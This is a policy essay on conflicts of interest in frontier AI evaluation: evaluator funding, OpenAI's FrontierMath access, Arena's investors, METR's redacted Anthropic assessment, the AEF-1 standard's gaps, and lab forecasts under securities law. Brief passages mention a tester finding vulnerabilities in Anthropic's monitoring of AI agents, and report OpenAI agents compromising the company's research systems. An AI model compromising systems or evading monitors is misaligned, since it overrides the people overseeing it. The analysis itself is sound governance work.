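AI companies run most of the tests they cite when they release a model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) examined 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results. It matched each evaluation to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The other 166 or so came from outsiders, an average of about two per card.

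The same few outside evaluators appear on different developers' model cards, and some take money from the developers they help to evaluate. One study found that the evaluators' funding is concentrated in a small group of foundations, companies and governments, significantly more than chance would produce. The study made this comparison because even random funding would look somewhat concentrated. If each of 20 grants came from one of ten funders at random, some funder would usually make four or more of them.

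If three evaluators depend on the same foundation, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, even though the foundation doesn't decide what they find. A change in the foundation's priorities could also hurt all three at once.

The study could use only what evaluators and funders disclose. Developers write the system cards, so the count would miss any unflattering outside test that a company left out. The count also gives a short quiz the same weight as weeks of expert probing. The 68% figure shows who does the testing, but not whether the results are biased.

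A company's own staff can test a model earlier than outsiders can and see more of how it works. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* lists AI companies as one of four possible developers of evaluations, alongside government, government contractors and outside groups with grants. It weighs the companies' conflicts of interest against the information and skill that a good test needs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise "where appropriate", which leaves developers a lot of room to decide when they need one.

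### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, released a very difficult mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. Dozens of mathematicians wrote problems for it, and Epoch kept most of them secret so that companies could not train their models on the answers. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

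Around the same time, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Many of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was paying for the work, or that it had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's agreement with OpenAI had stopped it from disclosing the partnership until about the time of the o3 announcement. After one of Epoch's contractors complained publicly in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

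OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch planned to check OpenAI's results with a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI had not seen, but that set was still unfinished in January. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the public release was a different model from the one announced in December, the two tests used different sets of problems, and OpenAI may have used more computing power in its own test.

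OpenAI was competing on a test while holding most of the answers, and the public didn't know. The payment was probably a smaller problem, since good benchmarks are expensive and a sponsor with no access to the answers would have had little opportunity to distort the scores. If Epoch had disclosed the arrangement from the start, mathematicians could have considered it before agreeing to write problems, and readers could have treated the December score with more caution.

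Epoch AI now commits to disclosing any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. It says it aims to avoid subsidising companies by charging them at least as much as consultants do, and that it puts the profits into its own work. Disclosure deals with the secrecy, but a sponsor could still have access to a test it is competing on, as long as Epoch disclosed it.

Epoch also holds AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio. One benchmark result is unlikely to change the portfolio's value much. If an organisation held $1 million of these shares and a striking score raised their price by 1%, it would gain $10,000. Investing in an index fund that covers the whole stock market would reduce this incentive but not remove it, because AI companies now make up so much of the market.

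### Arena's customers and investors

Arena, which runs the leaderboard behind the "best AI model" contracts, began as a university project and became a company in 2025. That September it started selling evaluation services to businesses, including the AI developers it ranks. By the end of the year, these sales had reached an annual rate of about $30 million.

Users' votes give Arena less discretion than a panel of judges would have, and paying for private tests doesn't buy a developer a higher place on the public leaderboard. But selling these tests still gives Arena a reason to keep developers happy when it makes decisions that votes don't settle, such as how many private versions a company may test. The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion* was largely about such decisions. It began before Arena launched the paid service, so the sales can't explain the policies the paper criticised, but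 they make the same policies harder to defend.

Some of Arena's investors also own stakes in companies whose models it ranks. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz co-led Arena's $100 million funding round in May 2025, and Lightspeed took part. Andreessen Horowitz had led a large investment in the French developer Mistral in 2023, and Lightspeed had led a $3.5 billion round for Anthropic in March 2025.

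An investor with $1 billion in an AI company and $20 million in a leaderboard would gain $10 million if the AI company's value rose 1%, and lose the same amount if the leaderboard's value fell by half. Such an investor might not mind a ranking that helped the AI company, even if it somewhat hurt the leaderboard's reputation. Nobody has shown that an investor has influenced Arena's scores, and investors with stakes in rival developers would want different results. Arena could reduce the concern at little expense by publishing its investors' holdings in ranked companies and keeping those investors out of decisions about the leaderboard's rules.

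### METR's money and Anthropic's redactions

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has stricter funding rules. It studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. METR says on its website it has never taken funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from people who work at the leading ones. Most of its income comes from foundations and individual donors. It also lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters and has a small contract with the European AI Office.

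Even with these rules, METR secured about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page. But AI companies do give it large amounts of free use of their models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company withdrew this, METR would have to pay for it, so the gift has some of the same effects as money.

METR's donors can also have stakes in the companies it assesses. METR lists support recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Tallinn has also long funded research on the dangers of AI, so it is hard to say which result he would prefer. There is no sign that he has tried to influence one. Still, METR's rule against donations from lab staff would do little good if a large shareholder outside the company could donate without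 readers knowing.

In November 2026 METR published its most detailed study of a single developer, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR got more access than it had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

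METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done this and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

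The redactions matter because the remaining evidence fits very different conclusions. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores found them rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A reader with only these figures can't tell whether the pace of progress has barely increased or almost tripled. METR narrowed the range partly with evidence that readers can't see, though even METR said that 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising.

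Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. That explanation is plausible, since a description of how a company sped up its research would help its competitors. But a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same explanation, and only METR is in a position to tell the difference. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

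It also isn't obvious which result Anthropic would have wanted. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company's research is speeding up, but the same news may alarm regulators.

The best evidence of METR's independence is that it has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and poorly framed. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the report, Anthropic was less certain and said it was plausible that the speed had more than doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought Anthropic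 might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

Anthropic kept working with METR after the May criticism. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. This is somewhat reassuring, but the public can see only the criticisms METR published, not whether it softened others, and a company can choose evaluators whose criticism it expects to tolerate.

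METR had fewer problems with redactions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. The later assessment may have been harder to publish because it was about the methods that give a company its lead.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. In Gyges's view, METR has too few staff for the job, is too closely tied to Anthropic to be independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, whereas a bank can't send its government supervisor home. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which argues for putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, says that the first such projects involved few people, lasted a short time and covered a narrow range of activity. In March, for example,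 one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents.

That employee found several new vulnerabilities, so even a small, revocable arrangement can be useful, but it is weak evidence that an outsider is supervising the company. An evaluator that takes no fee may still need the company's permission to start work, see the evidence and publish it, and the company can use each of these permissions as leverage.

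### Shares, friends and job offers

Individual evaluators can have conflicts of interest even if their organisation has none. Shareholdings are the simplest of these conflicts to deal with. Anthropic says its outside evaluators should not own equity in the company. This does not cover shares in its competitors, which might rise if the evaluation goes badly for Anthropic.

Accountants have faced stricter rules for decades. In the United States, people who audit a public company may not own any of its shares, and neither may their spouses. An auditor who is discussing employment with a client must report the talks and stop working on the audit until they end. Since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, a firm also cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit as a member of that firm within the previous year.

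Similar rules apply to federal employees, including staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A criminal law forbids them to work on a specific matter that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. Employees whose shares create a conflict can sell them, step aside from the matter or ask for a waiver, and small holdings of publicly traded shares are exempt. Ethics rules also normally keep employees off specific matters involving a former employer for a year after they leave it.

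Much of the testing is internal, so the evaluators with the most shares are probably the companies' own staff. An employee who decides whether a model is safe to release may own shares worth far more than their salary. A company could pay these employees in cash instead, but it would have to match the value of the shares, or some of the best people would move to other teams. Even then, the testers would still report to managers who own many shares.

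METR discloses, in a passage quoted by Gyges, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties, such as having dated or lived with someone at the client, would probably have to step aside. It seems reasonable to apply the accountants' rule to evaluators' partners, housemates and close relatives, though a rule against knowing anyone at the company would be absurd in such a small field.

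People also move between labs, evaluators and government. Paul Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes many more overlaps among the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. For example, a METR board member used to advise Transluce, the nonprofit that founded and chairs the Forum.

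Bak-Coleman sees these overlaps, and the funding many members have received from donors in the effective altruism movement, as signs of capture by the AI industry. But those donors have often paid for research into how AI could cause a catastrophe, which seems unlikely to help the industry. Their funding may instead bias evaluators towards looking for dramatic dangers and neglecting ordinary ones such as bad medical advice. Bak-Coleman calls warnings that AI could destroy humanity "crank claims", so he and the Forum's members also disagree about what evaluators should look for.

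An evaluator who has just left a lab may bring shares, friendships and loyalty to old colleagues, while one who hopes to join a lab has a reason to please it. A cooling-off period, or compulsory gap between jobs, helps more with the first problem. If an evaluator would earn an extra $300,000 a year at a lab, a one-year wait costs them $300,000 but still leaves them $900,000 ahead over four years. The wait does at least stop a company from hiring its evaluator halfway through the test.

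### The Forum's conditions

In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist for outside evaluations, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest.

The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published in September 2026, sets further conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them. The evaluators should keep full editorial control and refuse any payment or reward that depends on their findings.

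The Forum's condition on other business would exclude some large firms. Anthropic has named Accenture, a consulting company, as one of its evaluators. In December 2025, the two companies had announced a partnership under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Anthropic's models and sell services based on them. If that business is still significant, Accenture probably could not meet the condition.

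The ban on rewards that depend on findings should also cover bets. If an evaluator buys contracts on a model's score before publishing it, the payout depends on the finding as much as a bonus from the developer would. The Forum was presumably thinking of payments from clients, but it could easily add a sentence forbidding staff to trade on anything they test. The charges over bets on KPMG's audit clients suggest that even a profession with detailed independence rules has to worry about such bets.

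An evaluator paid a flat fee can still have a financial incentive to avoid harsh findings. If it charges $200,000 a year and a harsh report cuts the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%, the report costs it an average of $60,000 in the following year. A multi-year contract would weaken this incentive, as long as the developer couldn't cancel it because of the findings.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has loopholes. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. This wording leaves out people who recently left such a company, finished consulting for one or received a job offer from one. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

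He gives examples of each gap. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but the checklist answer was still "No". A co-author of a Transluce report on GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI, the model's developer. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited on METR's report on four companies, including OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention his old job.

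None of these cases shows that anybody changed a finding. In the first case, Bak-Coleman's link leads to METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have disclosed more than the checklist required. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts could also cover a job offer. But a checklist exists so that evaluators don't have to decide what is worth mentioning. A question about the past four years and any current job talks would be easy to add. Disclosure seems too weak for job talks, and the accountants' rule of leaving the project is better.

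An evaluator's ties to a competitor are harder to deal with. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose them but doesn't bar it from the work. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rules of two American heart associations that write medical guidelines. An expert with ties to a competing drug company may join their panels' discussions but can't vote on the recommendations affected. Goodfire could similarly supply technical analysis while another evaluator wrote the conclusions.

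AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, and Bak-Coleman says it ignores the large body of research on conflicts of interest in other fields. Evaluators wrote it for themselves, so it is unsurprisingly gentler on them than on developers. Still, because the rules are published, he could point to specific gaps, which outsiders cannot do with a private contract.

### Other ways to pay

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine whole companies, including their security and decision-making, and state how much confidence each audit deserves. At the lowest of its four confidence levels, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Reaching the highest level, where auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, isn't yet technically possible.

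Proposals to protect auditors' independence include mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies in either direction, and standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor. Suppose a company has a serious fault that any one auditor would catch 70% of the time. If the company can quietly try three auditors and publish the best report, the chance that at least one misses the fault is about 66%, assuming the auditors work independently.

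The plan includes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms. It would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that might become auditors, including METR and Transluce, so they have a stake in demand for audits. But they would not obviously want a body that could withdraw their employers' accreditation.

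Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The best evidence that this could help comes from pollution audits. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

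The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. The researchers could also measure the same chimney again, but there may be no agreed way to measure whether an AI model is safe. Central funding alone might therefore do less for AI evaluation than it did in Gujarat.

Tech Policy Press published a proposal for AI companies to pay into a common fund for assessments. If five companies contributed equally and one left over a report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income, but the evaluator would not lose its whole fee. The companies could still threaten to leave together, so a compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary payments. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators as well as fund them. An evaluator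 that displeased this body could lose both its funding and its accreditation.

Evaluators funded by philanthropy aren't paid directly by developers, but the funding can be unpredictable, and short grants don't suit evaluation work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which focuses on Africa, argues that project funding can produce good individual evaluations but can't sustain permanent teams that monitor models as they are updated. Kenya's AI safety institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but apparently no computing capacity of its own. The paper recommends that developers also grant renewable multi-year access.

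Each of these safeguards leaves some pressure in place.

| Safeguard | Pressure it reduces | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fee that doesn't depend on findings | A reward for a good result | Hope of another contract |
| No shares in any AI developer | Gains or losses when a result moves share prices | Friendships and job offers |
| Cooling-off period | An immediate job as a reward | Jobs that start later |
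| Common fund | One company's threat to stop paying | Its control over access |
| Access for a fixed term | A threat to end access early | The decision to renew |

None of them deals with redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted version of their report and give the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator could then judge whether the redactions protected the company's methods or its reputation. This would be most useful in a case like METR's assessment of Anthropic, where the public has the conclusion but only the evaluator has seen both the evidence and the gaps.

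### Are there enough qualified people?

The main objection to strict rules is that few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and most of them learned how at an AI company or alongside people who work at one. METR's website, for example, lists about two dozen technical staff. Brundage and colleagues, who support cooling-off periods, also say that the number of auditors must grow quickly without lowering quality.

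Several reasonable conflict-of-interest rules can together exclude most qualified evaluators. As an invented example, suppose 100 people are qualified to assess a company's newest model, and 60 of them have worked at a big developer in the past four years. A four-year ban covering all developers would leave 40. If half of those own shares in a developer, have close friends at one or are discussing a job with one, excluding them too would leave 20, and not all of them would be available. A one-year ban on assessing only one's former employers would exclude far fewer people.

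An unqualified evaluator can do as much harm as a biased one, because a company can hide problems from someone who doesn't know where to look. People who recently worked at a lab may be the best at spotting what it has left out, which is a good reason to let them advise on an evaluation but a weaker one for letting them write its conclusions.

The scarcity argument also applies to some rules more than others. An evaluator loses no expertise by refusing to let staff bet on the models they test. It loses very little by asking about job talks, and it can replace one person on a project more easily than it can find a whole new team. Selling shares is harder when the company is private, because staff may be able to sell only at certain times. Until they can, they could work on evaluations that don't affect the value of those shares, if there are any.

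A second opinion helps when conflicts can't be avoided. In its letter, the Forum asks AI companies to give access to several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree with one another and with company staff. METR partly did this when it told readers that its own team was not unanimous about its estimate of Anthropic's progress. Two teams with different funders and friends would be more convincing than one, but they would still share an important conflict if both had to ask the same company for access.

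## Should AI company staff publicly predict what their own systems will do?

Much of what the public hears about future AI systems comes from the people building them, many of whom own shares in the companies they work for. Sports leagues let players make predictions about their own games. In January 1969 Joe Namath, the New York Jets' quarterback, guaranteed that his team would win the Super Bowl, although bookmakers favoured Baltimore by about 18 points. The Jets won, and the guarantee made him famous. If he had also bet on the game, he could have been suspended, as two star players had been in 1963. Referees can neither bet nor make such guarantees, because they have to be neutral, and the league would have taken one who guaranteed a win off the game.

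### Closer to a promise or to a bet?

Lab employees who own shares are somewhere between Namath guaranteeing a win and a player betting on the game. Nobody expects them to be neutral about their own models, and they gain from doing their jobs well, as a player with a win bonus does. But a win bonus pays only after the win, while a share price depends on what investors believe today, so a forecast can make the forecaster money long before anyone knows whether it is right. Namath would have been in a similar position if he had owned a betting slip that he could sell to fans after making his guarantee.

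The sums can be very large. Executives must file a notice when they trade their company's shares. In his, *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026), Anthropic's finance chief reported buying 830,000 shares at $1.299 each under an option on 27 November and selling them the same day for $90 to $92, a gain of about $74 million before tax. He kept about 14.6 million shares and options, including some in a trust and some he has yet to earn. A 1% rise in a $90 share price would make them worth about $13 million more. Nothing connects his sale with a forecast, but with that much at stake, few people could be indifferent to what investors think of Anthropic's next model.

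Most employees can't move their company's share price by writing online that AI will soon do all programming, but a chief executive might. The conflict of interest is therefore worst among the few people whose forecasts the public takes most seriously.

A staff forecast about the company's own systems can mislead in three ways. It can raise the value of the forecaster's shares even if it is wrong. The company can treat it as a target, in which case a correct forecast reflects what the company chose to work on more than how fast AI is improving. And the company may decide for itself whether the forecast came true.

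### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* noted that he spoke on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise money. Potential investors were among those listening, though the timing doesn't prove that he made the predictions to attract them.

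The forecast was also a plan from the start. Altman called the two goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) cites a report in MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had refocused its entire research operation on these goals. There is nothing wrong with a company working hard to keep a promise, but outsiders learn less about how fast AI is improving in general from a goal to which a company has assigned its whole research staff.

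OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September 2026 that the company had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complained that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI had also filed on 8 June to sell shares to the public, according to PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026).

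Some of the evidence measures how much researchers use AI agents rather than how good the agents are. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, and agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out, that ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

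OpenAI's data on success are more relevant. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over the last six months more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks are much shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition. An AI system also judged which tasks succeeded, and the company left out unclear results.

The claim may still be true, since human interns need help too and the definition allows for human direction. But so loose a goal would have been easy to meet. In March 2026 AI Productivity had described the promised intern as a system that could run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries. Altman's phrase "intern-level" was vague enough to cover both that reading and the easier one OpenAI adopted in September.

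A public deadline could also discourage a company from stopping work when it finds a danger. But on 20 July, less than seven weeks before its announcement, OpenAI shut down a service used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research systems. It then paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. The pause is good evidence that this deadline didn't override everything else, although OpenAI may already have had most of what it needed to declare the goal met.

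The March 2028 goal is more ambitious and just as vague. Press reports have called it a fully automated or fully autonomous researcher, while OpenAI now describes a system that can "work under human supervision" to advance AI research. The company has about 15 months to publish a clear test. For example, outsiders could choose 50 research problems for both the system and human researchers to work on, and judges could compare the results without knowing who produced them. If OpenAI is publicly traded by March 2028, an announcement about the goal could move its share price within minutes.

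### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic judged a forecast about itself while it was selling shares. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the earlier pace. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

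Anthropic revised its description of this risk twice in about two weeks. On 26 October 2026, in its first public filing for the share sale, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. The day before, it had published a document concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall direction.

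Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, so every extra dollar on the price would bring the company about $801 million more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets AI that improves AI as the company's core business plan, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. On this reading, investors would learn from the announcement that the plan was working.

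Declaring early could also cost Anthropic money. At the threshold, the company plans to keep records of its critical AI development and search them for suspicious behaviour by both humans and AI systems. In the same filing, it warned investors of "political backlash" over its views on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A company that only wanted to avoid burdens would have waited for the doubling to show up in its data, so Anthropic's early declaration is some evidence of good faith.

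Declaring early also makes sense because by the time test scores show that research has sped up, the research behind them is finished, and safety measures that start then are late. But outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic did not name the future models or state how much acceleration it expected or when. METR, which thought the company might already have crossed the threshold in the summer, said Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing some material, including forecasts for future models. Zinner found no announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

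### When declaring AGI had a price

The clearest case of a company with a financial stake in its own declaration was OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from 2019, when OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, its new investor.

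OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and the charter's definition left plenty of room for argument. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that the companies agreed in 2023 to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This threshold was easier to assess than the charter's definition, but it measured commercial success, so a product with unremarkable abilities might have met it by selling well enough.

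In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure again. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise run through 2030. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 whether or not the panel verified AGI.

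Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of $30 billion in annual revenue. Declaring AGI a year earlier would save OpenAI $6 billion. Microsoft would lose that money, but it also owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. If the declaration raised OpenAI's value by 10%, Microsoft would gain $13.5 billion. So Microsoft could not be relied on to resist a premature declaration, which was a good reason to bring in an outside panel. But the panel could only check a declaration that OpenAI had chosen to make, so it could not have helped if OpenAI had reached AGI and kept quiet.

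The companies dropped the arrangement on 27 April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. This removed the conflict more thoroughly than the panel did, because neither company's payments now depend on a declaration of AGI. It also left the panel with no obvious purpose, so if OpenAI does declare AGI, no outside body is responsible for checking the claim.

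### Who has forecast AI best?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that company leaders were not among the worst forecasters, despite their stake in the outcome. They were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted for six months' time took between six and 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also expected too little.

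This is useful evidence, but it covers one short period in which AI improved unusually fast. Anyone who always predicts rapid progress will do well in such a period, even without inside knowledge, and badly in the next slow one. Leaders also make many loose remarks, so their score depends on which ones the scorer counts. They can also make some forecasts come true, as OpenAI did with Altman's forecast about its research intern, which the company itself judged exactly right.

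Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked survey forecasts against benchmark scores, which are harder to argue about. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI first recorded a result of 66.3% and called the forecast fairly close, then corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the error. The survey covers only a few tests in one year, and a median can't show whether people with shares in AI companies did better or worse than other forecasters.

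Forecasts over longer periods are rarer. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a survey in which 352 AI researchers had predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years after the survey, it judged their overall view of the pace of progress "just right". But large errors in both directions can cancel out in an overall verdict, and a survey of researchers in general is a poor test of how well company insiders forecast.

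Nobody has yet compared forecasts of the same events by people with and without a stake in them, using enough events to rule out luck. A simple study could compare lab leaders' predictions about their own models with their predictions about rivals' models. Research on Google's internal prediction market gives some reason to expect a bias, since Google employees were more optimistic on days when the company's shares were rising.

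### What the law allows companies to say

US securities law punishes people who mislead investors about something important, and for most public statements investors must prove that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. An executive who sincerely expects an automated researcher by March 2028 can therefore miss the date without breaking the law. But repeating that date to investors after the company's engineers have predicted 2032 may be fraud, even if the company's shares aren't listed on an exchange.

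The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies that file regular public reports extra protection from private lawsuits over their forecasts. Investors generally can't win if the company labelled the statement as a forecast and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. The Act doesn't protect companies from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator, and it doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. OpenAI didn't have this protection when Altman announced his two dates, because it was a private company that didn't file such reports.

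The rules for the offering documents are stricter still. A company is liable for an important false statement or omission in its registration statement even if nobody meant to mislead. In a 2015 case about the drug services company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can be misleading if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. For example, if Anthropic's internal forecasts had mostly pointed to a slowdown, its statement about the threshold could have been misleading even if its leaders believed it. The same law also gave Anthropic a strong reason to disclose the decision, because buyers could have sued if it had kept quiet and the news had later hurt the share price.

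Companies must also be careful what they say publicly around a share offering, because anything that stirs up interest in the shares before they publicly file a registration statement can count as an illegal offer. SEC rules allow a bare notice, such as Anthropic's (2026) June announcement that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement and had not yet set the price or number of shares. A company preparing its first offering may keep publishing ordinary facts about its business, but the SEC rule that protects this doesn't cover forecasts. In 2004 Playboy published an interview with Google's founders days before the company's first share sale, and Google responded by adding the whole interview to its prospectus.

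Three months after filing for its own offering, OpenAI wrote that it was making "strong progress" towards its 2028 goal. A research post for the general public isn't obviously an attempt to sell shares, but cautious lawyers would have preferred to cut the sentence. These rules protect investors from hype, but they may also keep executives quiet about dangers while many people are paying attention to the company.

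### How stock analysts handle it

Analysts at investment banks also publish forecasts that can make them or their employers money. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, many of them praised companies whose share sales their banks were arranging or hoped to arrange. Henry Blodget of Merrill Lynch privately called one company a "piece of junk" while his firm was recommending it to clients. In April 2003 ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle claims about such research. They also agreed to separate their analysts from their investment bankers and to give clients independent research. Blodget and Jack Grubman, a telecoms analyst, accepted lifetime bans from the industry. A judge loosened some of the terms in 2010, and the rest ended in late 2025, by which time general rules addressed most of the same issues.

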